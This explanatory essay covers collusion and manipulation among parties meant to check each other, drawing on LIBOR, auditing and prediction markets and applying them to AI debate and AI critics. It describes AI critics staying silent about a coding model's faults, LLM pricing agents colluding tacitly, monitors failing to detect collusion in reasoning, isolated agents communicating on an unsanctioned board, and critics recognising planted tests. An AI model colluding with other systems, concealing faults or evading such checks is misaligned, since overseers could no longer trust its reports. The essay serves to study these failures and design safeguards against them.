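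Traders with opposite bets don't generally cancel out each other's attempts to manipulate the outcome. *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2007) considers an optimist and a pessimist who can each spend effort to help or harm a project they have bet on. If the two are equally cautious, their efforts cancel exactly only when the price is 50%. Otherwise the trader whose own estimate is closer to 50% pushes harder, because a given effort changes the probability more near 50%. The market then raises or lowers the project's chance of success, and much of the effort is wasted.

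### LIBOR and the limits of trimming

The London Interbank Offered Rate, or LIBOR, resembled Chakraborty and Das's game. It was a benchmark interest rate used in contracts with a face value of at least $500 trillion. Each business day, a panel of banks submitted the rates at which they believed they could borrow. Many of these banks also traded contracts whose payouts depended on LIBOR.

As a safeguard, the calculation trimmed the extreme submissions before averaging the rest. Suppose eight banks submit 0.66%, 0.67% and so on up to 0.73%, and the rule drops the two highest and the two lowest. The benchmark is 0.695%. If the bank at 0.69% submits 0.90% instead, the benchmark rises to 0.7025%, and submitting 5% would raise it no further. Trimming therefore prevents this bank from raising the benchmark by more than 0.0075 percentage points, or three-quarters of a basis point.

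Now suppose the banks at 0.67%, 0.68% and 0.69% all submit 0.73%. The benchmark rises 2.75 basis points to 0.7225%, although no submission is outside the usual range. Three banks acting together move it more than three times as far as one acting alone.

The FSA's *Final Notice* (2012), in which the UK's financial regulator fined the Swiss bank UBS £160 million, describes coordination of this kind. On 29 June 2009, a UBS trader told the employee who submitted the bank's yen rate that each basis point was worth $2 million to him. He asked for 0.74% or 0.75%, and the submission went from 0.72% to 0.75%. At $2 million per basis point, moving the lone bank's submission in the example would earn him $1.5 million, and moving all three banks' submissions would earn him $5.5 million. The same trader made more than 80 documented requests for help from people at four other panel banks. He and at least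 three colleagues also made more than 1,000 requests to brokers, who were in regular contact with the banks. The FSA concluded that trying to influence several banks increased the risk to the published rate because of how the calculation averaged submissions.

The lies were also small enough to avoid being trimmed. A UBS manager refused to move a submission seven basis points from the truth because he feared the panel would expel the bank. The bank then submitted a rate two basis points below his own unbiased figure.

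Opposing interests gave little protection because the trader could buy off the people who held them. When a request might have cost someone money, he offered a side trade that let both gain from the same false rate. Brokers received payments for their help, and some skewed the market estimates they sent to banks, made false offers and altered the prices on their screens. A bank that relied on this information could submit a false rate while trying to be honest, and no rule for combining submissions could have corrected the error. UBS's internal auditors examined the business five times without noticing the manipulation.

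During the financial crisis, banks had a shared reason to submit low rates, since a high one suggested that lenders didn't trust them. The CFTC (2012), the US derivatives regulator, found in its order against Barclays that the bank lowered its submissions for this reason. Barclays believed that the other banks' rates were too low. When most of a panel skews its submissions in the same direction, trimming the extremes discards the honest submission.

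Courts have since overturned some of the criminal convictions. In *R (Respondent) v Hayes (Appellant); R (Respondent) v Palombo (Appellant)* (2025), the UK Supreme Court unanimously quashed the convictions of the former traders Tom Hayes and Carlo Palombo. The judge at Hayes's trial had told the jury that, as a matter of law, a submission influenced by trading advantage could not be honest. The Supreme Court held that whether such a submission was honest was a question of fact for the jury, though it also found "ample evidence" on which a properly directed jury could have convicted him. According to *Criminal proceedings/matters concluded* (2025), a bulletin from the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the British investigation had led to nine convictions, including these two, and five of the others may also be unsafe. The ruling concerned the fairness of the trials and did not reverse the regulators'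 findings against the banks.

Hayes's defence relied on LIBOR allowing more than one honest answer. A bank could usually borrow at a range of rates, and he admitted trying to get submitters to choose whichever rate in that range suited his trades.

### Choosing among winning arguments

A debater has a similar freedom, even when the verdict is right and no bad argument would have won the judge over. Holland and colleagues describe it by separating two goals. The task objective is what the rules reward, which in debate is winning. A latent objective is anything else the debater wants from the exchange. The debater's total payoff is

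*task objective + λ × latent objective*

where λ measures how much it cares about the second goal.

In one of their examples, a debater has to show that a bridge is unsafe. It also wants the judge to believe that neglected maintenance caused the damage, which is not under debate. Suppose one honest argument wins 95% of the time, and another, equally honest, wins 94% of the time but also leaves the judge with that belief. A debater that values the belief at more than a hundredth of a win will choose the second argument, and its opponent gains nothing by objecting. The settlement covers too little of what the debater can influence, even though nobody has moved it.

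Holland and colleagues study this in doubly-efficient debate, where one side writes out every step and reports a probability at each. Honest estimates vary slightly by chance, so the judge has to tolerate small errors, and a debater can use that tolerance for its own ends. The paper measures the effect in bits of information about an unrelated yes-or-no question. (One bit settles a question that was evenly balanced.)

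With a fixed small bias, the information revealed grows at least in proportion to the number of rounds, until there is nothing left to learn. If 100 rounds reveal 0.01 bits, then at a proportional rate 1,000 rounds reveal 0.1 bits and 10,000 reveal 1 bit, which is the whole answer. Doubling the bias roughly quadruples the information, but a large bias gives the opponent something to dispute. Long debates are therefore the most vulnerable, and they are also the ones in which an overseer most needs help.

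A direct reward for accurate reports might not stop this. If the debater's latent objective outweighs the reward, the debater will forgo the reward, as the manipulator in the experiment by Deck and colleagues could accept trading losses.

The paper proposes a sliding-window consistency check instead. The opponent can still dispute a single report, but it can also object that the reports over the last *W* rounds lean in one direction. The judge then compares all the reports in that window with independent estimates and averages the differences. Honest errors tend to cancel out, so a steady lean shows up in the average. The smallest lean that the check reliably catches shrinks with the square root of *W*, so a window four times as long catches a lean half the size. In the theorem, an unbiased debater still wins at least 60% of debates in which it is right, while one whose bias is large enough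 for the window to catch wins less than 1%.

The check lets the opponent win the debate by exposing a bias that is too small to dispute at any one step. Under the old rules, it had no incentive to expose such a bias. The designer had to notice this problem and add the new ground for objection to the rules, so the check is an explicit safeguard that relies on an adversary to enforce it.

The check requires the judge to examine a whole window of steps rather than one. With the constants in the paper, the window has to be longer than 256 rounds before the check is guaranteed to catch any of the biases that the first theorem shows to be harmless to the verdict. If debates get longer but the window doesn't, a bias just below the limit can still reveal more with every round. Holland and colleagues present the check as a step towards a defence and limit their guarantee to the persistent bias they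 studied. They tested neither the problem nor the check on language models. The check also wouldn't help against the debater in the bridge example, who makes only accurate statements and gains influence by choosing which ones to make.

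## Collusion between parties meant to check each other

Collusion is coordination between parties who are supposed to check each other, with or without an explicit agreement. It can defeat an adversarial check in which everything else works, because the check depends on the opponent gaining more from exposing a problem than from staying quiet. The consistency check that Holland and colleagues propose gives an opponent another way to win, but it does not help if the opponent prefers to stay quiet.

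### The price of silence

Tirole (1985) uses a factory to explain the problem in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*. A worker makes pieces, some of them faulty. The owner can't judge their quality, so she hires an engineer to inspect a sample and report the number of faults. If the engineer and the worker can't pay each other, the owner can easily get an honest report. She pays the engineer a fixed wage, so he has no reason to lie, and pays the worker less when the engineer reports more faults.

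Secret payments ruin this arrangement. A worker who would lose pay over a bad report can offer the engineer part of that money to write a good one. In Tirole's example, the engineer is then useless to the owner, however much she pays him, because she sees only the deliveries and his reports. She can do better if she later observes something that depends on true quality, such as customer complaints, and ties the engineer's pay to it.

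In Tirole's 1986 version, the supervisor can hide evidence but can't forge it. The owner can then pay him for incriminating evidence, and honest reporting survives only if that payment exceeds what the worker would pay for silence. In the inspection game, the coding model gained 10 if a bad login change got through and lost 40 if the judge credited an objection. Silencing an objection that the judge would credit is therefore worth 50 to the model, so the critic's reward must be more than 50. It was exactly 50, so the critic would have no reason to prefer reporting to colluding.

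Doubling the penalty to 80 halves the checking needed to deter sabotage, but it also raises the most a saboteur would offer for the critic's silence to 90. Unless the critic's reward rises too, a harsher penalty makes the critic easier to bribe. Bribery is harder when favours lose value on the way to the critic. If only half of a favour's value reaches the critic, a reward above 45 is enough to prevent bribery even with the harsher penalty.

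A large reward for reporting faults prevents the coding model from bribing the critic. But if the critic can forge evidence, the reward also encourages it to invent faults and to extort favors from the coding model by threatening to invent them.

Tirole expected most hidden payments to be favours rather than money, like the side trades in the LIBOR case. He cites the sociologist Michel Crozier, who studied two French state organisations and found that foremen usually sided with their employees. Long relationships make favours easier to exchange, and Tirole thinks this helps explain why organisations use outside consultants and move civil servants between posts.

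Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, apply the economics of principal-agent problems to groups of AI agents. A supervising model assigns subtasks and sees what the other agents send back, but usually not everything they have read or the reasoning behind their answers. The paper's case study is a single agent that secretly pursues its own goals, but two agents could use the same gap in the supervisor's information to hide a deal between them.

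### How a deal can hold without a contract

Two models can't sign an enforceable contract to go easy on each other, but they may not need one if they expect to meet again. Suppose each gets *C* per round while both go easy and *N* per round while both compete. A party that competes while the other is still going easy gets *D* for that round. Both then compete in every later round, a response economists call a grim trigger. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses it to model two sellers who could keep their prices high.

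Let δ be the weight a party puts on the next round, between 0 (it doesn't care) and 1 (it cares as much as about this round). Colluding for good is worth *C* ÷ (1 − δ). Betraying the partner now is worth *D* + δ*N* ÷ (1 − δ). Colluding is at least as good if

*δ ≥ (D − C) ÷ (D − N)*

Suppose two models take turns reviewing each other's code. Each gains 3 a round if both go easy and zero if they compete. A model that betrays the other gains 8 once, and the two compete from then on. Collusion can last only if each model values the next round at least (8 − 3) ÷ 8, or 0.625, times as much as the current one. At that weight, an endless series of 3s is worth exactly the 8 gained by betrayal.

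The weight can also stand for the chance that the two will meet again. If that chance is 0.625, they average fewer than three rounds together, so they can sustain a deal without a long relationship. If a betrayal yields 30 instead of 8, the threshold rises to 0.9. It also rises if betrayals are hard to notice, because a party can then cheat its partner without ending the deal. If the partner notices only half of the betrayals, the threshold in the first example rises from 0.625 to about 0.77.

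Collusion fails, at least between perfectly rational players, if both know which round is the last. Neither has anything to lose by betraying the other in that round, so both will. They then have no later cooperation to preserve in the round before it, so both will betray each other there too, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to the first round.

### What constant-sum rewards remove

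In a constant-sum game, the players' rewards always add up to the same total. Kenton and colleagues followed this rule by giving the solver a reward of *r* and the critic 1 − *r*. Two evenly matched debaters can still agree to take turns winning, but each would also win half the time by competing. The deal therefore gains them nothing, so *C* equals *N* and the threshold is 1. A party that cares even slightly less about the next round than about this one will not keep such a deal.

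Collusion therefore needs a gain from outside the rewards, which could be saved effort. Suppose the rewards add up to 1 and the effort of competing reduces each debater's payoff by 0.1. Competing is then worth 0.4 on average, going easy on each other is worth 0.5, and attacking a passive partner is worth 0.9. The threshold is (0.9 − 0.5) ÷ (0.9 − 0.4), or 0.8. If the effort reduces the payoff by only 0.02, the threshold is 0.96. Training doesn't normally penalise a model for thinking hard, so going easy normally saves nothing. If a developer penalised long reasoning to cut computing costs, both debaters could gain by going easy.

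A shared outside aim is harder to counter. If winning is worth 1 to the critic but approval of the login change is worth more than 1, the critic will not report a fault, even if it never meets the coding model again. This requires no deal or threat of punishment, and the reward rule won't change the critic's behavior unless the stakes rise.

Giving up the constant-sum rule can encourage collusion, even when the reason sounds sensible. A designer might reward both debaters when both answers seem good, or penalise both when a debate is inconclusive. Kovařík and Carey warn that such rules would encourage a bargain of the form "I won't tell on you if you don't tell on me". Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters for honesty, but thought such changes seemed to make the design worse, because debate relies on each side gaining by pointing out the other's flaws.

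Sellers in a market can all profit at their customers' expense, so studies of pricing probably overstate the risk of collusion in a two-sided, constant-sum debate, where one side's gain is the other's loss. These studies are a better guide to a panel of AI reviewers who all get a bonus when a project ships on time.

### Pricing algorithms and petrol stations

In the best-known experiment, Calvano and colleagues (2020) had two copies of a simple learning algorithm, Q-learning, set prices repeatedly in a simulated market. Q-learning keeps a running estimate of the reward from each action in each situation. The copies couldn't communicate and nobody told them to cooperate, but their prices settled above the competitive level. Lee (2026) recounts in *Who Leads and Who Collects* that they also learned to punish a price cut and then return to the high price, as the repeated-game account predicts.

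Researchers disagree about how general such collusion is. Some argue that apparent collusion can arise merely because the algorithms don't try enough alternatives. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, paired seven other learning algorithms in a market where the cheaper seller gets every customer. Of the 21 pairings without an algorithm called UCB, 20 ended near the competitive price, though some took millions of rounds to get there. Two copies of UCB kept prices close to the maximum.

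Assad and colleagues (2024) studied real markets in Germany where two petrol stations competed for local drivers. According to Lee's summary, margins rose after both stations adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. If the software had only helped each station judge demand, a lone adopter would probably have gained something too, so the pattern suggests that the software weakened competition between the stations. The study can't show whether it did so by punishing price cuts.

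### Two ways for traders to hold back

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2024) found two mechanisms that lead trading algorithms to collude. They adapted the Kyle model, in which informed traders hide their orders among those of noise traders, and used Q-learning algorithms as the informed traders. Each algorithm knew what the asset was worth. If they had all traded heavily on that knowledge, the price would have moved close to the true value, leaving little profit. Instead, they learned to trade less than they would in competition, so they all earned more and the price became less accurate.

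In some markets, trading algorithms colluded by punishing heavy trading. An algorithm couldn't see the others' orders, but a price far from the usual level suggested that someone had traded too heavily. All the algorithms then traded aggressively, which reduced everyone's profits. This works only if prices reveal the other traders' orders but don't react so strongly to informed trading that the profit disappears. Dou and colleagues show that these two conditions can't both hold when noise trading is heavy or when prices are already efficient.

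The algorithms still held back in those markets, but the cause was a shared error in how they learned. Suppose a heavy order earns 16 or loses 4 with equal probability, depending on what the noise traders do, while a light order always earns 3. The heavy order is better, with an average of 6. An algorithm that tries it once and loses 4 will rate it below the light order and stop using it, so it never corrects that estimate. An algorithm that gains 16 will try it again and arrive at a more accurate estimate. In this simplified case, at least half of the algorithms settle on the light order. If all the traders use equally naive algorithms, their shared caution keeps profits high even though none of them is threatening the others.

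Dou and colleagues call the first mechanism "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity". Heavy noise trading prevents the traders from enforcing a collusive deal, but it doesn't restore competition.

An AI critic could learn the same kind of caution. If a noisy judge rejects its first few valid objections, training may discourage it from objecting, and it then objects too rarely to learn that valid objections can be rewarded. The reviewer would see a critic that never objects to the coding model's work and might wrongly suspect the two of colluding.

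### Language models as sellers

Fish and colleagues had GPT-4 agents set prices in the market that Calvano and colleagues had used. The agents were told to maximise long-run profit and couldn't communicate with each other. Prices soon rose above the competitive level. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) notes that small differences in prompt wording considerably changed how far prices rose.

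These sellers were copies of one model with equal information. Keppo and colleagues tested sellers that differed, mostly using agents built on the open model DeepSeek-R1. Two patient sellers, whose prompts told them to care about long-run profit, set prices 22% above the competitive level. The gap fell to 10% when one of them cared only about immediate profit, and to 7% when one had less access to its competitor's past prices. Both results fit the repeated-game account, in which a deal needs patience and a way to notice when the other seller breaks it. Pairing a language model with a Q-learning algorithm left prices 2 to 8% above the competitive level.

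Pairing a larger model with a smaller one made almost no difference, and prices were still 21% too high. The larger model set the price and the smaller one followed. So using a weaker model as the critic may not be enough to prevent collusion.

The number of sellers had an uneven effect. Prices were 36% too high with three sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five. Lee's results, however, show that four sellers can collude very successfully. His experiment used the cheapest current models from four companies, with as little reasoning as each allowed, and ran every market 20 times for 200 rounds. He measured collusion by

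*(average profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)*

This index is 0 when the sellers earn what they would in competition and 1 when they earn what a monopoly would. Markets with four sellers averaged 0.79 for Claude, 0.72 for Gemini, 0.24 for DeepSeek and −0.15 for GPT. GPT's figure was negative because its prices drifted above the level a monopoly would choose, not because its sellers competed, so both the sellers and their customers did badly.

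The table compares mixed markets with the average of the single-model markets they combine.

| Models in the market | Index when mixed | Average of the separate markets |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Claude and GPT | −0.04 | 0.32 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | −0.11 | 0.04 |
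| All four | 0.02 | 0.40 |

Using models from different companies didn't reliably prevent collusion, and the most collusive market had a mix of models. Using all four models seems to have reduced collusion, but with seven mixtures tested, chance could plausibly explain even that difference. In the mixed markets, the models that raised the price earned less than those that charged slightly less. Gemini, for example, opened and settled at high prices, and the other models in its markets took more of the profit.

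The way these sellers kept prices high doesn't fit the grim trigger well. Each seller earned 0.20 a round at the monopoly price and 0.08 in competition, and could earn 0.34 by cutting its price to 1.50 while the others held theirs. By the formula, a deal would need a δ of about 0.54. But after the first 30 rounds, Gemini lowered its price in response to only 22% of new undercuts, and Claude to 18%. The threat of punishment was weak, yet hardly any seller took advantage of this by undercutting. The models seem to have stopped trying new prices once prices were steady, which is closer to Dou and colleagues' second mechanism than to their first.

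Bichler and colleagues found that the way a company connects a model to the market also affects prices. In one set-up, the model saw the unedited record of recent rounds, including its competitor's prices, and chose a new price each round. Two such sellers could keep prices high even where the cheaper one got every customer. In another, the model received a summary every 25 rounds and gave a set of probabilities from which a program drew the prices. Two of these sellers moved towards the competitive price. The set-ups differed in several ways at once, so this comparison can't show which feature mattered. Still, a developer building a critic has reason to consider how much it should see of earlier rounds and of its opponent's record.

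### Telling agents that someone is watching

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) tested whether a warning is enough to prevent collusion. It used two copies of a small DeepSeek reasoning model as sellers in a market like Calvano's and measured profit with the same index.

| Added to the prompt | Index, with 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.44 ± 0.14 |
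| Your behaviour will be monitored | 0.28 ± 0.18 |
| Your thoughts will be monitored | 0.44 ± 0.23 |
| Both | 0.28 ± 0.15 |

The warning about behaviour reduced collusion only slightly, and the margins of error are so wide that the reduction could be due to chance. The warning about thoughts had no visible effect. Telling the model to avoid collusion lowered the index to 0.19, but the average price rose from 1.67 to 1.90, which was worse for customers. GPT-5.4, a more capable model, responded better to instructions of this kind, so the failure may be partly due to the small model's confusion.

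Reading the agents' reasoning didn't help much either. The team altered the model's internal activity to make it more or less collusive, which moved the index between 0.01 and 0.78. Another copy of the model read the reasoning and estimated how likely it was that the agents were colluding, but its estimate stayed between 32% and 34%. Seven judge models, tested in two ways, also failed to track the change. Because the researchers imposed the change from inside the model, collusion that a model arrives at by itself might be easier to detect in its reasoning.

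Lee's sellers often wrote about collusion in their notes, but these mentions were a poor guide to their prices. DeepSeek used "collude" or "collusion" in 34% of its entries, more than Gemini or Claude, although its markets were much more competitive than theirs. An overseer gets more reliable evidence from what the parties do, such as how often a critic reports faults that the overseer has planted.

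### Drexler's case for diverse systems

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler argues that an overseer can prevent collusion even among AI systems much more capable than people, an argument he returned to in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025). He says collusion is easiest among a few similar systems that can communicate freely, meet repeatedly, see each other's actions and know all this about one another. It is also easier if their agreement can survive a few defectors. An overseer can reverse each condition by using many systems with different histories and goals, restricting their communication, giving each a single decision and keeping them ignorant of the wider situation.

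Most of these measures fit the repeated-game formula. A system that makes one decision and keeps no memory has no future cooperation to preserve, and a system that can't see what the others did can't punish a betrayal. Drexler adds that developers have ordinary reasons to work this way, since several different critics find more errors than one, and a fixed model that handles each problem separately gives more stable results.

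Having more critics helps most when one honest report is enough to expose a fault. Suppose ten critics have all found the fault in the login change, and each has a 20% chance of reporting it instead of colluding with the others. If they decide independently, there is an 89% chance that at least one will report it. If they are copies that always make the same choice, the chance is 20%, the same as for a single critic. The case for using many critics therefore depends on their diversity as much as their number, and on the judge believing the one that reports the fault.

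Restricting communication is also hard. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents meant to be isolated from one another communicated on an unsanctioned message board.

Opponents of Drexler's view reply that very capable systems would not need a message board to collude. If all of them do better by cooperating against the overseer, each may be able to predict that the others will cooperate and do the same. Setting rewards so that the systems would rather expose each other helps only if the overseer knows what they want. Drexler answers that his opponents treat every capable system as an agent with lasting goals of its own, whereas an overseer can build systems that each perform one limited task. He also thinks that rejecting the approach outright requires a stronger argument than a general appeal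 to how clever the systems would be.

Current AI systems give the sceptics some further support:

- Shared weights (the numbers a model learns in training) make two copies easy for each other to predict. In Lee's experiment every Gemini seller in every run opened at a price of exactly 3.00, and every Claude seller at 2.50. They had a common starting point before they had seen a single price.
- Shared training data can do something similar for models from different companies. As Keppo and colleagues point out, language models have read textbook accounts of how competing firms behave, so they may know what a tacit deal looks like without anyone explaining it.
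- Self-preference could make a critic lenient towards work that resembles its own. Lee cites a 2025 study by Papachristou and Yuan in which language models forming networks preferred to link to models like themselves. But he also cites an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in which pairs of the same model did not collude more strongly than mixed pairs.

None of this shows that copies will collude in a debate. The critic that Kenton and colleagues trained had the same weights as the solver, yet it drifted towards attacking correct answers rather than letting wrong ones pass. The constant-sum reward seems to have outweighed any tendency for the copies to cooperate. But the model was solving mathematics problems, with no obvious aim outside the task that both roles could share.

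Drexler's argument applies poorly to debate as developers usually train it. The debaters are two copies of one model that interact repeatedly, and he lists small numbers, similarity and repeated contact among the conditions that favour collusion. His argument is much stronger for a large group of separately trained critics, but such a group costs more, and someone has to keep its members isolated from one another.

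### Coordinated silence and shared blind spots

A critic that doesn't report a faulty change may have missed the fault, or may have found it and kept quiet. Keeping quiet is collusion if the critic expects something in return. Missing the fault requires no motive, since two models with similar training may both misread the same line because they learned the same mistaken habit. They would do so even if each had a strong incentive to beat the other.

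Lee's Gemini markets show how easily an observer can mistake matching choices for collusion. In four of the 20 runs, the sellers all opened at 3.00 and stayed there because they stopped looking for a better price. That was so far above the monopoly price that each earned less than half of what it would have earned under competition, whereas a successful cartel wouldn't cost its members money. But the agents described the situation as a stable cooperative equilibrium, so an investigator who saw the identical high prices and read those notes would suspect a cartel.

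Shared blind spots limit how many more faults extra reviewers can catch. Suppose each reviewer misses 40% of faults. The table compares reviewers whose errors are independent with copies that all miss the same quarter of faults and err independently on the rest.

| Number of reviewers | Faults that all miss, independent errors | Faults that all miss, shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
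| 2 | 16% | 28% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 25% |

The first extra copy is still useful, but the next eight together remove only three percentage points. Agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks. An overseer who assumes the copies are independent will be almost certain there is no fault after ten clean reports, but a fault in the blind spot would produce the same ten reports. Peer scoring has the same weakness because it compares reviewers with each other, and two reviewers who share a blind spot will both miss a fault in it.

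Reviewers who talk to each other can end up making the same errors instead of independent ones. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) reports that debaters in one type of debate copied each other's arguments almost word for word instead of checking the facts themselves. The judge then hears the same reasoning twice and may count it as confirmation.

These failures also need different remedies. Coordinated silence depends on what each party gains, so an overseer can counter it by raising the reward for reporting, separating the parties, or using the leniency, sanctions and detection that competition authorities rely on. If a critic can't detect the fault, a higher reward won't help, and the overseer needs a different model, a test or some other outside evidence. In the learned caution that Dou and colleagues describe, the critic may be able to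 detect the fault but has stopped trying to report it. The developer would have to make it object often enough during training to learn that valid objections are rewarded.

An overseer can try to tell these cases apart by planting a fault in a code change and showing the change to the critic twice. The first time, the critic believes a stranger wrote the code, and a correct report earns a large reward. The second time, it believes its usual partner wrote the code, and the reward is the usual one. If the critic reports the fault only the first time, it may be protecting its partner, but the larger reward could also explain the difference, so the overseer should then vary the partner and the reward separately. If it doesn't report the fault either time, it probably has a blind spot or has learned not to object. Pointing it to the faulty line can help show which.

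This test assumes that the critic doesn't recognise it as a test. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* compares the danger to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars ran cleanly only under test conditions. A colluding critic that recognised a planted fault could deliberately not report it either time. The overseer would then spend money on a more diverse panel when the problem was collusion.

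## Which explicit safeguards repair which failures

A field experiment with pollution auditors in India is the best evidence that a well-chosen safeguard can work. The auditors could find violations but had little reason to report them.

### Auditors paid by the plants they audited

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants that are likely to pollute heavily to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure pollutants in its air and water, and report to the regulator. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to change these rules for a randomly chosen half of 473 plants.

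Under the ordinary rules, an auditor who reported violations risked losing the client. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000. Many auditors therefore probably skipped some measurements. In the inspection formula, the cost of looking was higher than the payment for it, and the reward for a valid objection was negative.

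The experiment changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, so plants could no longer shop for a lenient one.
- A central pool paid every auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. These back-checks came from colleges that never audited plants of this kind, so they had no clients to please.
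- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked plants audited under the ordinary rules, without warning the plants' auditors. In the table, "just below the limit" means between 75% and 100% of the limit.

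| | Ordinary rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Airborne particle readings that auditors put just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Airborne particle readings that back-checks put just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

The new rules reduced false reports by about 80% but didn't eliminate them. Auditors still reported far more readings just below the limit than the back-checks found.

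About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, while the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This is probably because honest reports changed behaviour mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was up to 1.5 times over the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded it tenfold.

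Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new rules, so better auditors can't explain the result. The firms could already measure pollution, and the reform gave them the money and the motive to do it honestly. Similar rules might help with a critic that has found the fault in the login change but has a reason to stay quiet, but they wouldn't help with one that reads the password check carefully and sees no problem.

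Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes only as a package, and they argue that the parts need one another. Without back-checks, an auditor could pocket a higher fee or pass some of it back to the plant. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable despite the back-checks. Two comparisons, neither randomised, give weaker evidence about individual parts. Reported pollution fell throughout the first year, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when accuracy pay began. Auditors at plants under the ordinary rules also reported more accurately after a surprise back-check.

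The researchers estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant, including some of the plants' spending on pollution control, and produced about $7,300 in benefits. They call these estimates far from definitive. The experiment lasted only two years, and they warn that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors.

A company could have the same problem with AI critics. Suppose the team that builds the coding model also chooses its critic and replaces any critic that delays too many releases. The team will end up with a lenient critic even if nobody meant to choose one. The company could instead have a separate office draw the critic at random from a pool, pay for its computing time and retest a fifth of its verdicts.

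These safeguards don't require an opponent. Gujarat's auditors gained nothing from finding against a plant, yet they became much more honest. The safeguards do require a result that someone else can check. An engineer can repeat a login test, but a second reviewer judging whether an argument is sound may just make the same mistake as the first.

### Limiting how far one trader can move the price

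In Gujarat, the regulator already distrusted the audits, but a manipulator can do more damage when nobody suspects manipulation. *Price Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Huang and Shoham, 2014) proposes limiting how far a trader can move the price in one turn.

Their market uses a market scoring rule, a formula that pays traders for improving a forecast. In the logarithmic version, a trader who moves the probability from *p* to *q* receives

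*b · log(q ÷ p)* if the event happens, and *b · log((1 − q) ÷ (1 − p))* if it doesn't,

where *b* sets the size of the stakes. If *b* is 100, a trader who moves the price from 50% to 80% gains 47 if the event happens and loses 92 if it doesn't, using natural logarithms. If she believes the true chance is 80%, she expects to earn 19 on average, more than she would from any other move. An honest trader who acts only once therefore moves the price to what she believes.

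The manipulator in Huang and Shoham's model cares only about pushing the price up, so losses don't deter him. If the honest trader knows who he is, she ignores his trade, and he can affect the final price only by trading last. If she suspects a manipulator but isn't sure, he varies the evidence he pretends to have, because always claiming the strongest evidence could give him away. If she suspects nothing, he trades as though he had the most favourable evidence possible, and she believes him.

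The trade limit is meant for this last case. Suppose the market puts the chance that the login change is safe at 50%, and the coding model is trying to raise the price. Without a limit, the model moves the price to 90%, and a trusting reviewer with mild doubts lowers it only to 85%. With a limit of five points per turn, the model can raise the price only to 55%. The reviewer then lowers it to 52%. Because she moved it less than the five points allowed, everyone can tell she has no more to add. The market closes once only one trader still has more to reveal, and here that trader is the model.

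In simulations with an unsuspecting honest trader, the price at this early close was more accurate on average than the price the market would eventually have reached. In the best cases, its error was about a tenth as large. With small enough limits, the manipulator stopped last in usually more than 80% of cases, compared with 50% by chance in a market of two. The method worked less well when honest traders also tended to have very favourable evidence, because they then looked like manipulators.

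One drawback is that the number of rounds grows exponentially as the limit shrinks, although the most accurate limits often needed fewer than ten rounds. The simulated manipulator also doesn't plan around the closing rule. In a market of two, a manipulator who did could move the price almost to the limit on his first turn. His gain would still be small, but the market would close before the honest trader could contribute her evidence by trading.

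An overseer could similarly let each statement in a debate change the judge's confidence by no more than ten points. This would reduce the effect of a dramatic lie, but also of a critic's discovery that the new code accepts a wrong password. The limit therefore suits claims that the judge can't check herself.

### Methods from cartel enforcement

Trade limits depend on the other traders being honest, so they don't help when traders collude. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) sorts the methods that people use against collusion into five groups and looks for an AI equivalent of each. Most of the equivalents are proposals with few experiments to support them.

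Leniency works by making cartel members distrust one another. The first to confess escapes punishment, so each has to worry that another will confess first. When truck makers fixed prices in Europe, MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing the cartel. The European Commission fined the others a total of €2.93 billion.

In the earlier example of two models going easy on each other's code, their deal could last if each valued the next round at least 0.625 times as much as the current one. If the overseer paid 10 to the first model to report the deal, betrayal would be worth 18 instead of 8, and the threshold would rise to about 0.83. Punishing the model that didn't report first would make waiting even riskier.

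Idowu and colleagues also describe a scheme by Banerjee (2023) that removes the fear of retaliation. If a colluding seller cuts its price, the platform guarantees that seller's revenue only if the others cut their prices to punish it. In theory, every seller then rushes to be first, prices return to the competitive level, and the platform never has to pay. A company could similarly protect a critic by promising to make up any reward the critic loses if the coding model retaliates against it for reporting a fault.

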